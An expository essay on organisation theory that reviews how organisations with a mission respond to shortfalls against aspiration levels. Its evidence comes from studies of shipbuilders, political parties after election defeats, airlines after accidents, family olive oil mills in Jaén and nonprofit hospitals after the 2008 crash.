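# How Organisations That Put a Mission First Respond to Poor Measured Performance

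## How organisations respond when performance falls below target

Performance feedback is the information an organisation gathers about how well it is doing, such as profits, votes, patients cured, or members gained and lost. One branch of organisation theory studies what managers do when that information is bad. Most of its evidence comes from business firms, where money usually comes first. Some organisations, such as churches, revolutionary parties and charities, put their mission first. A mission is the purpose an organisation says it exists to serve, as distinct from the resources it needs to survive. Leaders of these organisations may accept losses for the mission's sake that would get the head of an ordinary firm dismissed. It is hard to judge whether they keep setting bad results aside, and what eventually makes them adjust, without knowing how ordinary organisations behave.

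The standard account goes back to Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They belonged to the Carnegie School, whose theorists started from the limits of human reasoning. Managers cannot survey every option and pick the best, so they settle for one that is good enough, which the school called satisficing. To do this, they need some way to judge what is good enough.

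A goal is an outcome the organisation wants, such as profitability or safety. A metric is a quantity used to judge how the organisation is doing, such as its return on assets. The aspiration level is the lowest value of the metric that decision-makers regard as satisfactory, much like a pass mark. A performance shortfall is the amount by which measured performance falls below that level.

How an organisation responds depends more on whether performance falls below its target than on the raw figure. *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (Greve, 2003) illustrates this with General Motors, whose share of the US car market fell from 49% in 1980 to below 40% in 1987. GM was still the world's largest car maker and its profits were still high, but it had dominated the industry since the 1920s and its managers expected more. They opened a joint plant with Toyota, bought stakes in Suzuki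 and Isuzu, and created a new brand, Saturn, with a factory in Tennessee, well away from the company's Midwestern base. They also continued a factory automation programme that eventually cost $40 billion, but this was hardly a response to the lost market share, because they had announced it in 1979, before the loss became a problem.

### Targets that move

Managers can draw an aspiration level from two places. A historical aspiration level comes from the organisation's own past results, and a social one from the results of comparable organisations, which researchers usually represent by their average in the same year. For the historical kind the usual model is a simple updating rule:

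A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1−a)·P(t−1)

Here A(t) is the aspiration level, or target, in period t, P(t−1) is performance in the period before, and a is the weight on the old target, between 0 and 1. If a = 0.6, the first target is 100 and performance stays at 80, then the second target is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92. The third is 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 80 = 87.2, and later targets keep falling towards 80.

| Period | Performance | Adapting target | Shortfall | Fixed target | Shortfall |
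|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 92 | 12 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 87.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 84.3 | 4.3 | 100 | 20 |

Nothing has improved, yet the shortfall against the adapting target has shrunk from 20 to 4.3. With performance constant, each period simply multiplies the gap by a. Real targets may sink faster still. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, looked for the values of a that best fitted the investment decisions of Japanese shipbuilders, and arrived at 0.1 for return on equity, 0.2 for return on sales and 0.3 for return on assets. At 0.1, the shortfall of 20 would be down to 2 after a single year. (These are inferences from what the firms did. Nobody asked the managers what they regarded as satisfactory.)

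A mission can set a target that does not fall after poor performance. Suppose a charity exists to vaccinate every child in a district and reaches 80 in 100, year after year. Its mission fixes the target at 100, so the shortfall stays at 20. Taken literally, the theory implies that the charity's managers should keep looking for a remedy long after a firm with an adapting target would have stopped. This contradicts the common suspicion that people with a mission ignore bad results.

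This inference is uncertain, however, because an aspiration level is whatever decision-makers find satisfactory, and the charity's staff may come to think of 80 as a decent year whatever the founding charter says. Greve points out in *Structuring the situation* (2023) that an organisation can assign a number, but the recipient's commitment determines the working target. He also lists as an open question whether aspiration levels for other goals adapt as they do for profitability, which investors and analysts routinely compare with past years and with rivals.

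### The search for a remedy

When performance falls short, managers look for a change that will bring it back above the aspiration level, a process Cyert and March called problemistic search. They start close to the symptom and to what the organisation already does. If sales are down, for example, they look first at the sales department. They consider possible remedies one at a time, choose the first that seems good enough, and search more widely only if they find nothing suitable nearby or the chosen remedy does not work well enough. The remedies are mostly changes in behaviour, such as reorganised routines, new people or new equipment, rather than extra effort, because organisations tend to have high workloads already.

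The response also depends on slack, the theory's word for resources beyond what current operations need. Cyert and March's examples included wages higher than a firm had to pay and dividends higher than its shareholders required. Slack lets managers get through one or more bad years without changing anything, but it can also fund experiments that no shortfall prompted. In *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations*, Greve (2003) therefore modelled both low performance and excess resources as causes of higher research spending. In that model, managers launch the resulting innovations when low performance has made them more willing to take risks.

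The theory had little evidence behind it for thirty years. According to *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), a profile of Greve by INSEAD, the business school where he teaches, he found some in 1993 in data on radio stations that he had gathered for an unrelated dissertation. The data recorded each station's market share and its changes of format, which are risky because a station may lose its existing listeners. In the study he published in 1998, stations changed format less often the better they did relative to their aspiration levels, as the theory predicts. Rising performance above the aspiration level cut the rate of change sharply, but falling performance below it raised the rate much less, an increase Greve calls "barely perceptible" in his 2003 book. He concludes that managers seem willing to believe that all is well until they have strong proof to the contrary.

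This lowers the standard for judging an organisation with a mission. A charity whose directors do little after a bad year may be responding no worse than many companies do.

### When danger makes managers cautious

A rival prediction is that organisations in trouble change less. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argued that when an organisation's vital interests are threatened, its people take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both effects push the organisation towards its most practised response, which may be what caused the trouble. The paper described the same pattern in individuals and groups, and drew on existing research instead of new data. The idea became very popular, but it was not tested as thoroughly. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues,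 2025) reviewed four decades of its use and found that scholars had often strayed from its assumptions and had done little to develop it. The review called for work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

Audia and Greve's shipbuilding study offers a way to reconcile the two predictions. It draws on March and Zur Shapira's idea that managers watch two reference points, the aspiration level and the survival point, where performance is so low that the organisation fails. Managers attend to whichever is nearer. A firm with large reserves is far above its survival point, so its managers see a poor year as a gap to close and a gamble as worth taking. Managers of a firm with few reserves see the same poor year as a step towards bankruptcy.

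Audia and Greve studied factory expansion at 11 shipbuilders listed on the Tokyo and Osaka exchanges, using 178 firm-years of data from 1974 to 1995. Expansion is risky in shipbuilding because demand swings widely, the equipment is specialised and immovable, and these firms guaranteed their workers lifetime employment. Audia and Greve measured the growth of each firm's machinery and of a broader index that also included other fixed assets and the workforce. As a proxy for each firm's resources, they used its number of employees, which ranged from 538 at Naikai to 78,104 at Mitsubishi.

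With all the firms pooled, a return on equity below the historical target seemed to make no difference to machinery investment, but small and large firms reacted in opposite ways. The estimated coefficients imply that a return on equity ten percentage points below target was associated with about 7% less machinery at the smallest firm, other things equal, and about 30% more at the largest. The other measures gave mostly similar results, although on one of the four combinations (return on assets and the broader index) the largest firm showed no clear reaction. Lack of cash does not seem to explain the small firms' caution, since the estimates hold cash flow constant. Their caution was reasonable, because expansion significantly raised debts and the burden of interest at small firms but not at large ones. Performance relative to other shipbuilders made no difference, though it had mattered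 a good deal in the radio study, perhaps because radio stations resemble one another more than shipyards do.

The finding comes from only eleven firms in one industry, and the 30% figure describes the extreme end of the range. Still, it suggests that when a small, poor movement keeps its old methods after a bad year, this does not necessarily show conviction, since a small shipyard without such conviction would have done much the same.

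### How strong the response is, and whose

*Unfinished business* (Blettner, Kotiloglu and Lechler, 2023) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 205 studies, with 516 effect sizes and about 3.4 million firm-years. The responses ranged from research spending to risk taking and changes of strategy. Below the aspiration level, the correlation between performance and response was −0.076, meaning that managers did more as performance fell further, as Cyert and March predicted. But the effect is tiny, accounting for about 0.6% of the variation in what organisations do. It also varies a great deal between settings. Blettner and colleagues expect 95% of true effects to lie between −0.264 and 0.111, so in some settings organisations respond less as performance worsens, as the small shipbuilders did.

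Blettner and colleagues then asked whether it matters who is in charge. In studies that took account of the chief executive's tenure or experience, the correlation below target was −0.059, compared with −0.110 in studies that did not. The correlation was stronger in studies that took account of education or specialist background, at −0.166 compared with −0.078. They think that years in the job make managers overconfident and narrow their range of responses, while formal expertise gives them more options and a better sense of what they know. Salaries, bonuses and share options made no detectable difference below target, though they did above it.

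These comparisons are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they are between studies that included a variable on tenure and studies that left it out, not between long-serving chief executives and new ones. The figure for expertise is based on only nine effect sizes. This is not enough to conclude that a movement led by its founder for thirty years must be slow to learn, though that is plausible on other grounds.

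A more basic doubt is whether the evidence shows that managers compare results with a target at all. In *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, Sakhartov and Folta (2013) simulated agents who had no aspiration levels. In each period, every agent used past results to work out the expected payoff of five strategies and switched if another looked better than its own. The simulation ran 200 times with 100 agents over 30 periods, giving 600,000 observations. Sakhartov and Folta then calculated "aspiration levels" for these agents by the standard formula and fitted Greve's radio model to the data. They reproduced the pattern Greve had reported, including the steeper slope above the target. A statistical link between shortfalls and change therefore does not prove that managers compare results with a target, since they may be choosing the best option they can see. This does not refute the theory,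 as Sakhartov and Folta say, but it affects how to interpret inaction. Managers who change nothing after a bad result may have ignored it, or they may have looked at the alternatives and found none better.

### Research on one goal at a time

Cyert and March assumed that an organisation has several goals, each with its own aspiration level and someone responsible for it. Later research mostly dropped this assumption. Greve (2023) put the number of studies at well over 200, and most of them examine profitability, usually measured as return on assets. Some studies show that metrics other than profit can also set off a search. Radio stations with low market share changed their market position, and accidents have led firms to improve safety. But these studies, too, mostly follow one goal and the response to it.

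Many missions also fit the method badly. Profit is reported as a number every quarter, but justice, salvation and a safer world are not. Greve notes that putting a number on an ambiguous goal tends to narrow attention to the part the number measures. The method is harder to apply when an organisation has several goals, as most do, and the results conflict, such as when it loses money while its mission goes well, or makes plenty of money while its mission stalls. Its managers then have to decide which shortfall counts, and a theory tested mainly on return on assets gives little guidance on how they will choose.

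## What it means for a mission to come first

Managers usually weigh money against a mission by choosing between specific plans, where a plan that does more for one does less for the other. If the mission comes first, the plan they pick should reflect that, but "comes first" can mean at least four things.

Under absolute priority, managers choose whichever plan does most for the mission and consider money only to break a tie. Under greater weight, they trade the two goals off at a rate that favours the mission, so a large enough sum can still outweigh a small loss of progress. If the mission instead acts as a limit, managers reject any plan that would take progress below a set minimum, however much money it would bring in, and from the remaining plans they choose whichever brings in the most money.

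The fourth possibility is that managers attend to the mission before their other goals. Cyert and March observed that firms with conflicting goals often attend to them one at a time and never work out a trade-off, which they called sequential attention. A factory under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers may do first one and then the other. Greve used the idea in 2008 to explain how firms grow, treating size as a goal that managers turn to once profitability is satisfactory.

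A shortcut like this may be hard to avoid. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009) simulated organisations that had to do well on many loosely related measures at once. The simulated employees could not find changes that improved all the measures, so performance stopped improving. The problem was worse when their tasks depended more on one another.

An example shows how much the four rules can differ. Suppose the vaccination charity reaches 80 children in 100 and has a yearly surplus of $20,000. Its managers have come to regard 75 children in 100 and a surplus of $40,000 as satisfactory. They have four plans for next year.

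| Plan | Children vaccinated per 100 | Surplus | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send teams to every village | 90 | −$60,000 | Absolute priority |
| Send teams to the larger villages | 88 | −$10,000 | Greater weight |
| Carry on as now | 80 | $20,000 | Limit |
| Close the remotest clinics | 70 | $50,000 | First turn in attention |

Under absolute priority, managers choose the plan that reaches 90 children, even though it loses money. For the weighted rule, suppose managers value each extra child in 100 at $5,000. The plans are then worth $390,000, $430,000, $420,000 and $400,000 in the order of the table, so managers choose the second. A limit of 75 rules out closing the clinics, so managers carry on, which brings in the most money of the three remaining plans.

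Managers who use sequential attention check the mission first, see that coverage of 80 is above 75, and turn to the surplus. It is $20,000 short, and they close the clinics because nothing else will fix it. Coverage then drops to 70, which they will notice when they return to the mission. Treating 75 as a limit would lead to a different plan, because a limit still applies while managers are thinking about money.

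All four groups of managers could truthfully say that their mission comes first, but they would react differently to a bad financial year. Under absolute priority, a loss matters only if it will hurt the mission later. Under sequential attention, a loss matters once the mission looks satisfactory, which may never happen if the charity's target is to reach every child.

### Declared priorities and costly choices

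An organisation's declaration that its mission comes first is weak evidence that it does, because the declaration is easy to make and helps to attract donors, voters and recruits. Robert Michels argued a century ago that socialist parties had come to care more about their own survival than about overthrowing capitalism, which was still their declared purpose. Policies are also hard to interpret, because pursuing one goal can serve another. Van Nijnanten (2019), in *Parties under pressure*, a dissertation on how parties respond to heavy defeats, points out that a party can adopt a policy to win votes and claim to believe in it, or soften a policy it does believe in to win the votes it needs to enact the rest. An observer who sees only the policy cannot tell which goal it serves.

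An organisation's primary goal is the one that prevails when its goals conflict, so we can identify it by what the organisation gives up for it. In a 1989 survey, Michael Laver and Ben Hunt asked experts on each country's parties whether party leaders, if forced to choose, would drop policy objectives to get into government or give up a place in government to keep those objectives. This is the right question, but the answers are experts' predictions, not records of what leaders did.

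Even a real sacrifice does not by itself prove that an organisation puts its mission first. In the example, managers who only gave the mission greater weight would also choose the most expensive plan if they valued each extra child in 100 at more than $25,000. Their choice shows that the mission is worth at least that much to them, but not that they would pay any price. A loss is also weaker evidence if the organisation has plenty of spare resources, or if its managers expected a profit, since they then misjudged the market rather than chose to give up money for the mission.

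### Three kinds of shortfall and a pessimistic argument

An organisation's results can be bad in three ways, so the claim that it ignores bad results is ambiguous. A resource shortfall is a shortage of money, members, votes or market share. A mission shortfall is too little progress towards the mission. A method shortfall is evidence that a programme or technique does not do what the organisation adopted it to do.

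For the vaccination charity, a fall in donations is a resource shortfall. Reaching 80 children when the goal is 100 is a mission shortfall. If the charity texts parents appointment reminders and a trial shows that the texts make no difference to attendance, that is a method shortfall. Any of these can occur without the others. The charity may be rich and popular while its texts achieve nothing, or it may lose donors because it has moved its work to places with few donors but many children who need vaccinating.

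This difference matters when judging whether the charity's managers are being stubborn. If they accept lower donations to reach more children, they are doing what a charity is for. If they keep sending useless text messages, they are wasting money that could have paid for vaccinations, and their commitment to the mission doesn't excuse that, however strong it is.

Several ideas about organisations with a mission combine into an argument that they will not learn:

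1. Organisations respond mainly to shortfalls in their primary goal and tolerate the rest.
2. Progress on a mission is hard to measure, so people can explain bad results away.
3. Members who joined for the sake of the mission want to explain them away.
4. Nothing outside the organisation forces a correction in time.

Therefore organisations that put a mission first go on discounting bad results.

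The first premise alone would be fairly encouraging, because it implies that these organisations tolerate a lack of money or votes but respond strongly when the mission, their primary goal, goes badly. The second and third premises are needed to explain why they would fail to respond to that as well. The fourth is needed because an organisation could misjudge its results for years and still have to change course if its donors left or a regulator stepped in. All four premises are matters of degree, so the conclusion can only describe a tendency.

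The first premise is the easiest to test, since it applies to any organisation with more than one goal. Political parties are a good first case because they differ in what they want most, they publish their programmes, and every few years they get an election result that is hard to dispute.

### Parties after bad elections

Harmel and Janda (1994), in *An Integrated Theory of Party Goals and Party Change*, argued that parties change through specific decisions rather than simply drifting along with society. These decisions follow a new leader, a new dominant faction or a shock from outside. In their theory, each party has one primary goal, which may be policy, office, votes or democracy within the party, and the pressure to change is greatest when a shock damages that goal. A party that mainly wants votes should therefore react to losing them. One that mainly wants office should react to exclusion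 from government, even if its vote has held up, and a party devoted to its policies may react calmly to both.

The theory is hard to test because someone has to determine each party's primary goal. Harmel and Janda's own first test left goals out. In *Performance, Leadership, Factions and Party Change*, Harmel, Heo and colleagues studied 210 changes in the organisation and positions of three British and three German parties between 1950 and 1990. Bad election results could explain a good share of the changes, but parties also changed without them and stayed the same after them. New leaders and new dominant factions explained some of the rest.

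The same paper predicts that small parties that put ideology first and exist to promote a message will cope easily with defeat, because they expect to do badly. An unexpected success may unsettle them, because it strengthens the members who want a more professional, vote-seeking party. If this is right, good results may change an organisation with a mission more than bad ones do.

In *Changes in Party Identity*, Janda, Harmel and colleagues (1995) compared 78 pairs of consecutive election manifestos from eight parties in Britain, West Germany and the United States, for elections between 1945 and 1987. An existing database gave the share of each manifesto devoted to each of 54 topics, such as law and order or environmental protection. They correlated the shares in each pair. A correlation near 1 means that the party stressed the same topics as before, and one near 0 means that it had largely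 changed which topics it stressed.

They also rated each election from the party's point of view, on a five-step scale from calamitous to triumphal. They took account of the party's previous results, its rivals' results and what it had expected, so the ratings are much like the historical and social aspiration levels used for firms.

The average correlation between a party's old manifesto and its next one was 0.31 after a calamitous election, 0.36 after a disappointing one, 0.48 after a tolerable one, 0.50 after a gratifying one and 0.55 after a triumph. Janda and colleagues also identified the 17 most drastic overhauls, 15 of which followed a disappointing or calamitous election. Nearly half of all elections fell into those two classes, so about eight would be expected by chance. A bad result seems to have been almost necessary for a drastic change but far from sufficient, since fewer than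 half of the bad elections led to an overhaul.

The count of 17 leaves out two cases. West Germany's Christian Democrats appeared to rewrite their manifesto after their big election wins in 1953 and 1957. Janda and colleagues dropped both cases because the 1957 and 1961 manifestos had only about 50 sentences each, too few for stable percentages. That is a fair reason, but they found it after noticing that the cases did not fit. If both were included, 15 of 19 overhauls would still have followed bad elections.

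The study supports half of the first premise. Janda and colleagues treat all eight parties as "electorally motivated", and these parties did react to failure at elections. Janda and colleagues add that a party which cares more about its policies may keep them even after a heavy defeat, but they did not have a sample of such parties.

The study also measures what parties talk about, not what they propose, so it can miss large changes in policy, as the British Labour Party's case shows. *Annex*, a set of party case studies on the University of Bamberg's website, describes what happened after Labour lost office in 1979. The party's left blamed the defeat on a government that it said had betrayed socialist values. Labour's 1983 manifesto was its most left-wing for many years, promising nationalisation and economic planning, and it brought the party's worst result since 1918. Yet Janda and colleagues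 do not count the change from 1979 to 1983 among their 17 overhauls, presumably because Labour went on discussing much the same topics.

Labour responded to its 1979 defeat by moving in a direction that cost it more votes, because the faction gaining strength had its own account of why the party had lost. The party moved towards the centre only after further defeats. It reviewed its policies thoroughly after losing in 1987, dropped its commitment to public ownership of industry after losing again in 1992, and won in 1997 after 18 years in opposition. According to *Annex*, each defeat weakened members' resistance, and some gave up deeply held beliefs to get the Conservatives out. The Conservatives followed a similar path after 1997. When a senior figure suggested a softer line on public services, the outcry was so great that nobody tried again for years. The party lost in 2001, chose another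 leader from its right, and lost again in 2005.

### Do parties tolerate failure at their other goals?

The second half of the first premise, that organisations tolerate shortfalls in their lesser goals, has less support. Some of it comes from case studies that van Nijnanten reviews. Lars Bille found that losing office, rather than votes, shook the Danish Social Democrats. Wolfgang Müller was unsure whether electoral defeat had changed the Austrian Socialists much, and explained this by saying that their goal was office.

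Explanations like Müller's risk being circular. If a scholar infers a party's primary goal from the shocks it responds to, the theory can never be proved wrong, because any shock the party ignores is taken to have affected a lesser goal. The theory can be tested only if the scholar identifies the primary goal from evidence other than the party's response.

By Harmel and Janda's theory, the Dutch Christian Democrats should have changed drastically in every area after their heavy defeat in 1994. Fraser Duncan found that they changed their organisation but, puzzlingly, not their programme. He concluded that a theory built on a single goal is too simple. Van Nijnanten suspects that the puzzle arises partly from the habit of counting only moves away from a party's origins as change. The Christian Democrats had worked hard on their programme amid worries that the party was losing its identity,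 and a return to first principles can be mistaken for no change.

*Are Niche Parties Fundamentally Different from Mainstream Parties?* (Adams, Clark and colleagues, 2006) compared mainstream parties with niche parties, defined as communist, green and extreme nationalist ones, in eight Western European democracies from 1976 to 1998. When public opinion moved to the left or right, mainstream parties moved with it and niche parties did not. Adams and colleagues suggested that niche parties tend to put policy before winning office, and that their activists resist compromise.

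This seems to illustrate the first premise, but ignoring the average voter may also have been sound electoral strategy. Adams and colleagues also found that niche parties gained no votes by moving towards the centre. A green party's voters chose it because it was different, so leaders who cared only about votes might have kept it where it was too.

Bischof and Wagner (2017), in *What Makes Parties Adapt to Voter Preferences?*, tried to separate these explanations. They reran the earlier analysis on 148 party shifts, leaving out Spain, and confirmed the pattern. For each point that public opinion moved, they estimated that mainstream parties moved 0.95 points in the same direction and niche parties moved about 0.6 points in the opposite direction. They then replaced the niche label with measures of the three possible explanations: how far a party put policy before office, how much power its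 activists had, and how far it concentrated on issues that its rivals neglected.

For the first measure they used Laver and Hunt's question, answered on a scale from 1 (office first) to 20 (policy first). The estimated response to public opinion fell from 0.84 for a party rated 4 to roughly zero for one rated 14. This fits the premise, but the evidence is weak because the relationship was significant only at the 10% level, below the usual standard. Activists' power made no clear difference, but concentration on neglected issues did. That concentration was almost unrelated to whether a party put policy first, with a correlation of about 0.07.

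Bischof and Wagner illustrated the sizes of the effects with France's Front National in 1993, when the party moved right as French opinion moved left. In simulations, giving the party a broader range of issues changed its expected course considerably, while making it more interested in winning office had much less effect. When they extended the data to 2015, the simple distinction between niche and mainstream parties was no longer significant, but the effect of neglected issues remained. They could not extend the measure of policy-seeking because the expert ratings date from 1989.

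Much of these parties' apparent ideological stubbornness may therefore come from which voters they appeal to. The average voter does not want what they offer, so they learn little about their own supporters when the average voter's views change.

Schumacher, De Vries and Vis (2013), in *Why Do Parties Change Position?*, found that the balance of power between leaders and activists affects how strongly a party reacts to shifts among voters in general, to shifts among its own voters, and to exclusion from office. Their data, described in an earlier draft, *Why Political Parties Change Their Positions*, covered 55 parties in ten European democracies from 1977 to 2003. Schumacher, in *When does the Left do the Right thing?*, found a clearer pattern in welfare policy during the 1980s and 1990s, when many Social Democrats and Christian Democrats came to accept tighter rules and lower benefits.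 Parties controlled by activists followed their own voters, while parties controlled by leaders followed the median voter, the one in the middle of the political spectrum.

The activists in these parties took feedback from a smaller group of people, whose outlook was closer to their own. Such a party may be adjusting all the time, yet seem unresponsive to someone who watches only national opinion. The same can happen to an organisation with a mission if it pays close attention to its members and little to anyone else. How well this works depends on whether its members can tell how the mission is going, and a party's voters presumably know what they want better than they know which policies work.

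The evidence suggests that parties that want votes or office tend to react when they fail to get them. Parties that put policy first may react less to public opinion, but the effect is modest and uncertain, and other explanations could account for much of it.

### Airlines after accidents

Airlines generally declare that safety comes first, but they also have to make money. The two goals conflict when an accident casts doubt on an aircraft model that is expensive to replace. In *Safe or Profitable?*, Gaba and Greve (2019) studied whether airlines changed their fleets after accidents, and whether this depended on the airlines' profits.

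Researchers combined fleet records for passenger airlines worldwide with records of hull losses, which are accidents that leave an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. An airline replacing a suspect model usually sells the old aircraft at a discount and pays a premium for their replacements. One might expect profitable airlines to do this more often, because they can afford it.

Gaba and Greve report the opposite in *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, published by INSEAD Knowledge. Among airlines with better than average safety records, low-profit airlines increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, and high-profit ones by 29%. Among airlines with worse than average records, the less profitable were 50% more likely to sell than the more profitable. Less profitable airlines were also more willing to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst.

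None of the four ranking rules, in its simple form, predicts this. If managers attended to profit first, airlines with low profits would have dealt with their finances and left the fleet for later. If safety had absolute priority, profits should have made no difference to the response, except perhaps by limiting what a poor airline could afford. Gaba and Greve conclude that managers who fall short on several goals begin to worry about the firm's survival and prioritise whichever goal they think matters more to it. A rich airline can survive a crash and the scandal that follows, but a struggling one may not. Audia and Greve explained the caution of the small shipbuilders in much the same way.

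The finding suggests that safety mattered to these managers at least partly as a means of survival. If they had valued it only for itself, it is hard to see why they would care more about it in a bad year or be swayed by the newspapers. But the evidence is also consistent with a real concern for safety. Gaba and Greve mention that senior managers of a struggling airline may suspect that cost-cutting elsewhere has made flying more dangerous, and replace aircraft to compensate. Bad press may also have drawn their attention to real faults in a model. And an airline short of money has other reasons to get rid of aircraft, so an accident may only have determined which ones it got rid of.

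A cleaner test would look at safety that neither passengers nor reporters can easily see. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University came closer to this by studying how often accidents and less serious incidents happened. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes his analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The period had 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a parked plane. The risk was highest when an airline's profits were very close to its target, which was based on its own recent performance. For every 10% that profits deviated from the target, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. If the effect compounds, an airline 30% away from its target had about a fifth fewer accidents than one right on it. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents and found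 the same pattern.

Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal when they are close to it. An airline just short of its profit target can still reach it through small savings, while one far short cannot and one far ahead has no need to. Madsen does not think that anyone consciously decides to spend less on safety for the sake of a target, and his data do not show what managers or mechanics did. He suggests reminding staff, when the target is close, that safety comes first.

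Safety here looks more like a minimum standard than an absolute priority. US airlines stayed far above any reasonable minimum throughout the period. Madsen cites an estimate that someone who took a domestic flight every day would go 36,000 years, on average, before dying in a crash. Above that minimum, airlines still seem to have traded off safety and profit slightly, even though the industry declares safety to be beyond price.

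Gaba and Greve studied different decisions from Madsen. A board that replaces a fleet knows it is making a choice about safety, but the many people involved in a hurried inspection may not see it that way. So an airline could respond vigorously to a crash and still let standards slip slightly when it was close to a profit target. An outsider who saw only its response to the crash would think better of its priorities than one who also saw the inspections.

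The airline evidence suggests that the first premise needs correcting. Organisations may respond most to shortfalls in their primary goal while they are secure, but their priorities can change when they are close to failure. Airlines in trouble put safety first because another crash could have put them out of business. By the same logic, a charity or party in trouble would put money or votes first because it needs them to survive. But airlines are businesses, and better evidence on this point comes from family firms, hospitals and communes, where people knowingly give up income for something they value more.

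## When money runs short and something else matters more

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that organisations tolerate shortfalls in their lesser goals. This is easiest to check where people can see what they are giving up. For much of the twentieth century, for example, families that owned olive oil mills in southern Spain could make their business much safer by joining a cooperative, but they would lose control of the mill.

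### Olive oil mills

*Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms* (Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues, 2007) used government registries to follow every mill in the province of Jaén from 1944 to 1998. Families owned 1,237 mills at some point in that period. The registries also listed 229 companies with unrelated investors and 320 cooperatives.

The financial case for joining a cooperative was strong. Under the most recent tax law, cooperatives paid no tax for ten years and half the normal rate after that. They guaranteed members a price per ton of olives, sold the oil and helped members get loans. Joining cost very little, and a cooperative could rarely refuse a mill. Most mill owners lived in small farming towns where everybody knew all this, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for staying out.

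But the decision was irrevocable. The family's name came off the mill, nearly all families sold their plant and equipment to the cooperative, and the former owners then had one vote among about a hundred. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues use the term "socioemotional wealth" for what the family stood to lose, which is the non-financial benefits of owning a firm, such as identity, influence and the continuation of a dynasty. Preserving this wealth mainly benefits the owners, unlike a charity's mission, but it is still a non-financial goal that conflicts with financial ones, which testing the premise requires.

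The study used a Cox model, which estimates how a characteristic changes the rate at which something happens. The coefficient for the effect of family ownership on joining a cooperative was −4.47, which means multiplying the rate by e^−4.47, or about 0.011. Taken at face value, family mills joined at about 1% of the rate of other mills, after allowing for size, technology, rainfall and many other factors.

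That figure is suspiciously extreme, and the paper describes the variable behind it in two incompatible ways. In one, the variable separates family mills from all others. In the other, a mill scores 1 while it stays in family hands and 0 once it becomes part of a cooperative, so the variable would partly record the outcome it is meant to explain. This problem affects comparisons among family mills less. Founding families who ran their own mill were the most reluctant to join a cooperative. The rate of joining was about five times higher where later relatives owned the mill and hired managers ran it. This is what one would expect if the families cared about keeping control.

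Mills that stayed in family hands failed at nearly twice the rate of the others (the coefficient for failure was 0.66). They also sold less than comparable mills. Yet as their prospects worsened compared with the past, family mills became more reluctant than other mills to join a cooperative, according to a further analysis that Gomez-Mejia and colleagues describe but do not print.

A family could understand its mill's poor results and still refuse to join. Joining meant losing control for certain, while staying independent meant losing it only if the mill failed. A family that cared only about keeping control would therefore refuse unless failure was certain, even though its refusal may look like a clear case of ignoring bad results.

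Wishful thinking could also explain the refusal. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues suggest that some owners may have accepted that independent mills often fail while believing that theirs would not. The registries record families' actions but not their beliefs, so we cannot use them to distinguish between the two explanations. They also omit inherited wealth and earlier land purchases, which may have made independence less dangerous for some families than it appears.

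Some families, including founding ones, did give up control. The study does not explain why they differed, but their neighbours may have influenced them. Each additional mill in the district that had joined a cooperative in the previous five years raised a mill's own rate of joining by about 55%. Perhaps joining became more respectable, or a growing cooperative was harder to compete with.

Families that stayed out seem to have been careful in other ways. Their sales volume varied less from year to year than that of other mills, which Gomez-Mejia and colleagues take as a sign that they avoided risky projects. Like the small Japanese shipbuilders, they may have felt too close to failure to take risks. Variation in tonnage is a crude measure of risk-taking, though, and a family with no ambition to grow would also have had steady sales.

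Later research examines when family firms take risks. *Best Among the Worst or Worst Among the Best?* (Gómez-Mejia, Chirico and colleagues, 2022) compares the returns to risk in financially distressed and healthy family firms. It treats a risky decision as a mixed gamble, one that could bring gains as well as losses. *Are family owners willing to risk “rocking the boat”?* (Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues, 2025) proposes that families differ because some owners see their circumstances as largely fixed, while others think they can change them. Two families with the same attachment to their firm may therefore respond differently to the same bad year. If this is right, knowing a firm's primary goal is not enough to predict what its owners will do when money runs short.

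### Hospitals that lost part of their savings

A hospital has to keep spending money on its mission, unlike a family that can keep control of its mill by turning down an offer. Most American hospitals are nonprofits, which have no shareholders, and many have an endowment, a pool of invested savings. The 2008 stock market crash sharply reduced the value of these endowments. In *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?*, Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017) studied what the hospitals did next.

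The stock market crash is useful to researchers because hospitals lost money for reasons that had little to do with how well they treated their patients. Without such a shock, it would be hard to tell whether a hospital closed a clinic because it was short of money or because the clinic was bad. AcademyHealth, an American health research organisation, pointed out in a commentary that researchers had no large recent cuts in public payments to study instead. Dranove and colleagues argued that a hospital would react to a stock market loss as it would to a cut in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

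The test assumes that a hospital that cares only about profit already charges whatever price earns the most and offers only profitable services. If its savings shrink, the same price still earns the most, so as long as it can borrow, it has no reason to change anything. A hospital that raises its prices after a loss must therefore have been charging less than it could. One that closes a loss-making service must have been keeping it open for some reason other than profit, possibly its mission.

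The average hospital did not raise its prices, but hospitals with substantial market power did. Dranove and colleagues found no evidence that hospitals spent less on treatment and no change in the profitable services they offered. An earlier version of the study, *How do Hospitals Respond to Negative Financial Shocks?* (2013), gives more detail about the cuts. In a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Do hospitals cost shift* (2013), it reports that hospitals reduced large investments in advanced medical records and cut back unprofitable services such as trauma centres and treatment for alcohol and drug addiction. The economists found no sign of staff cuts, whereas universities had cut staff after the same crash.

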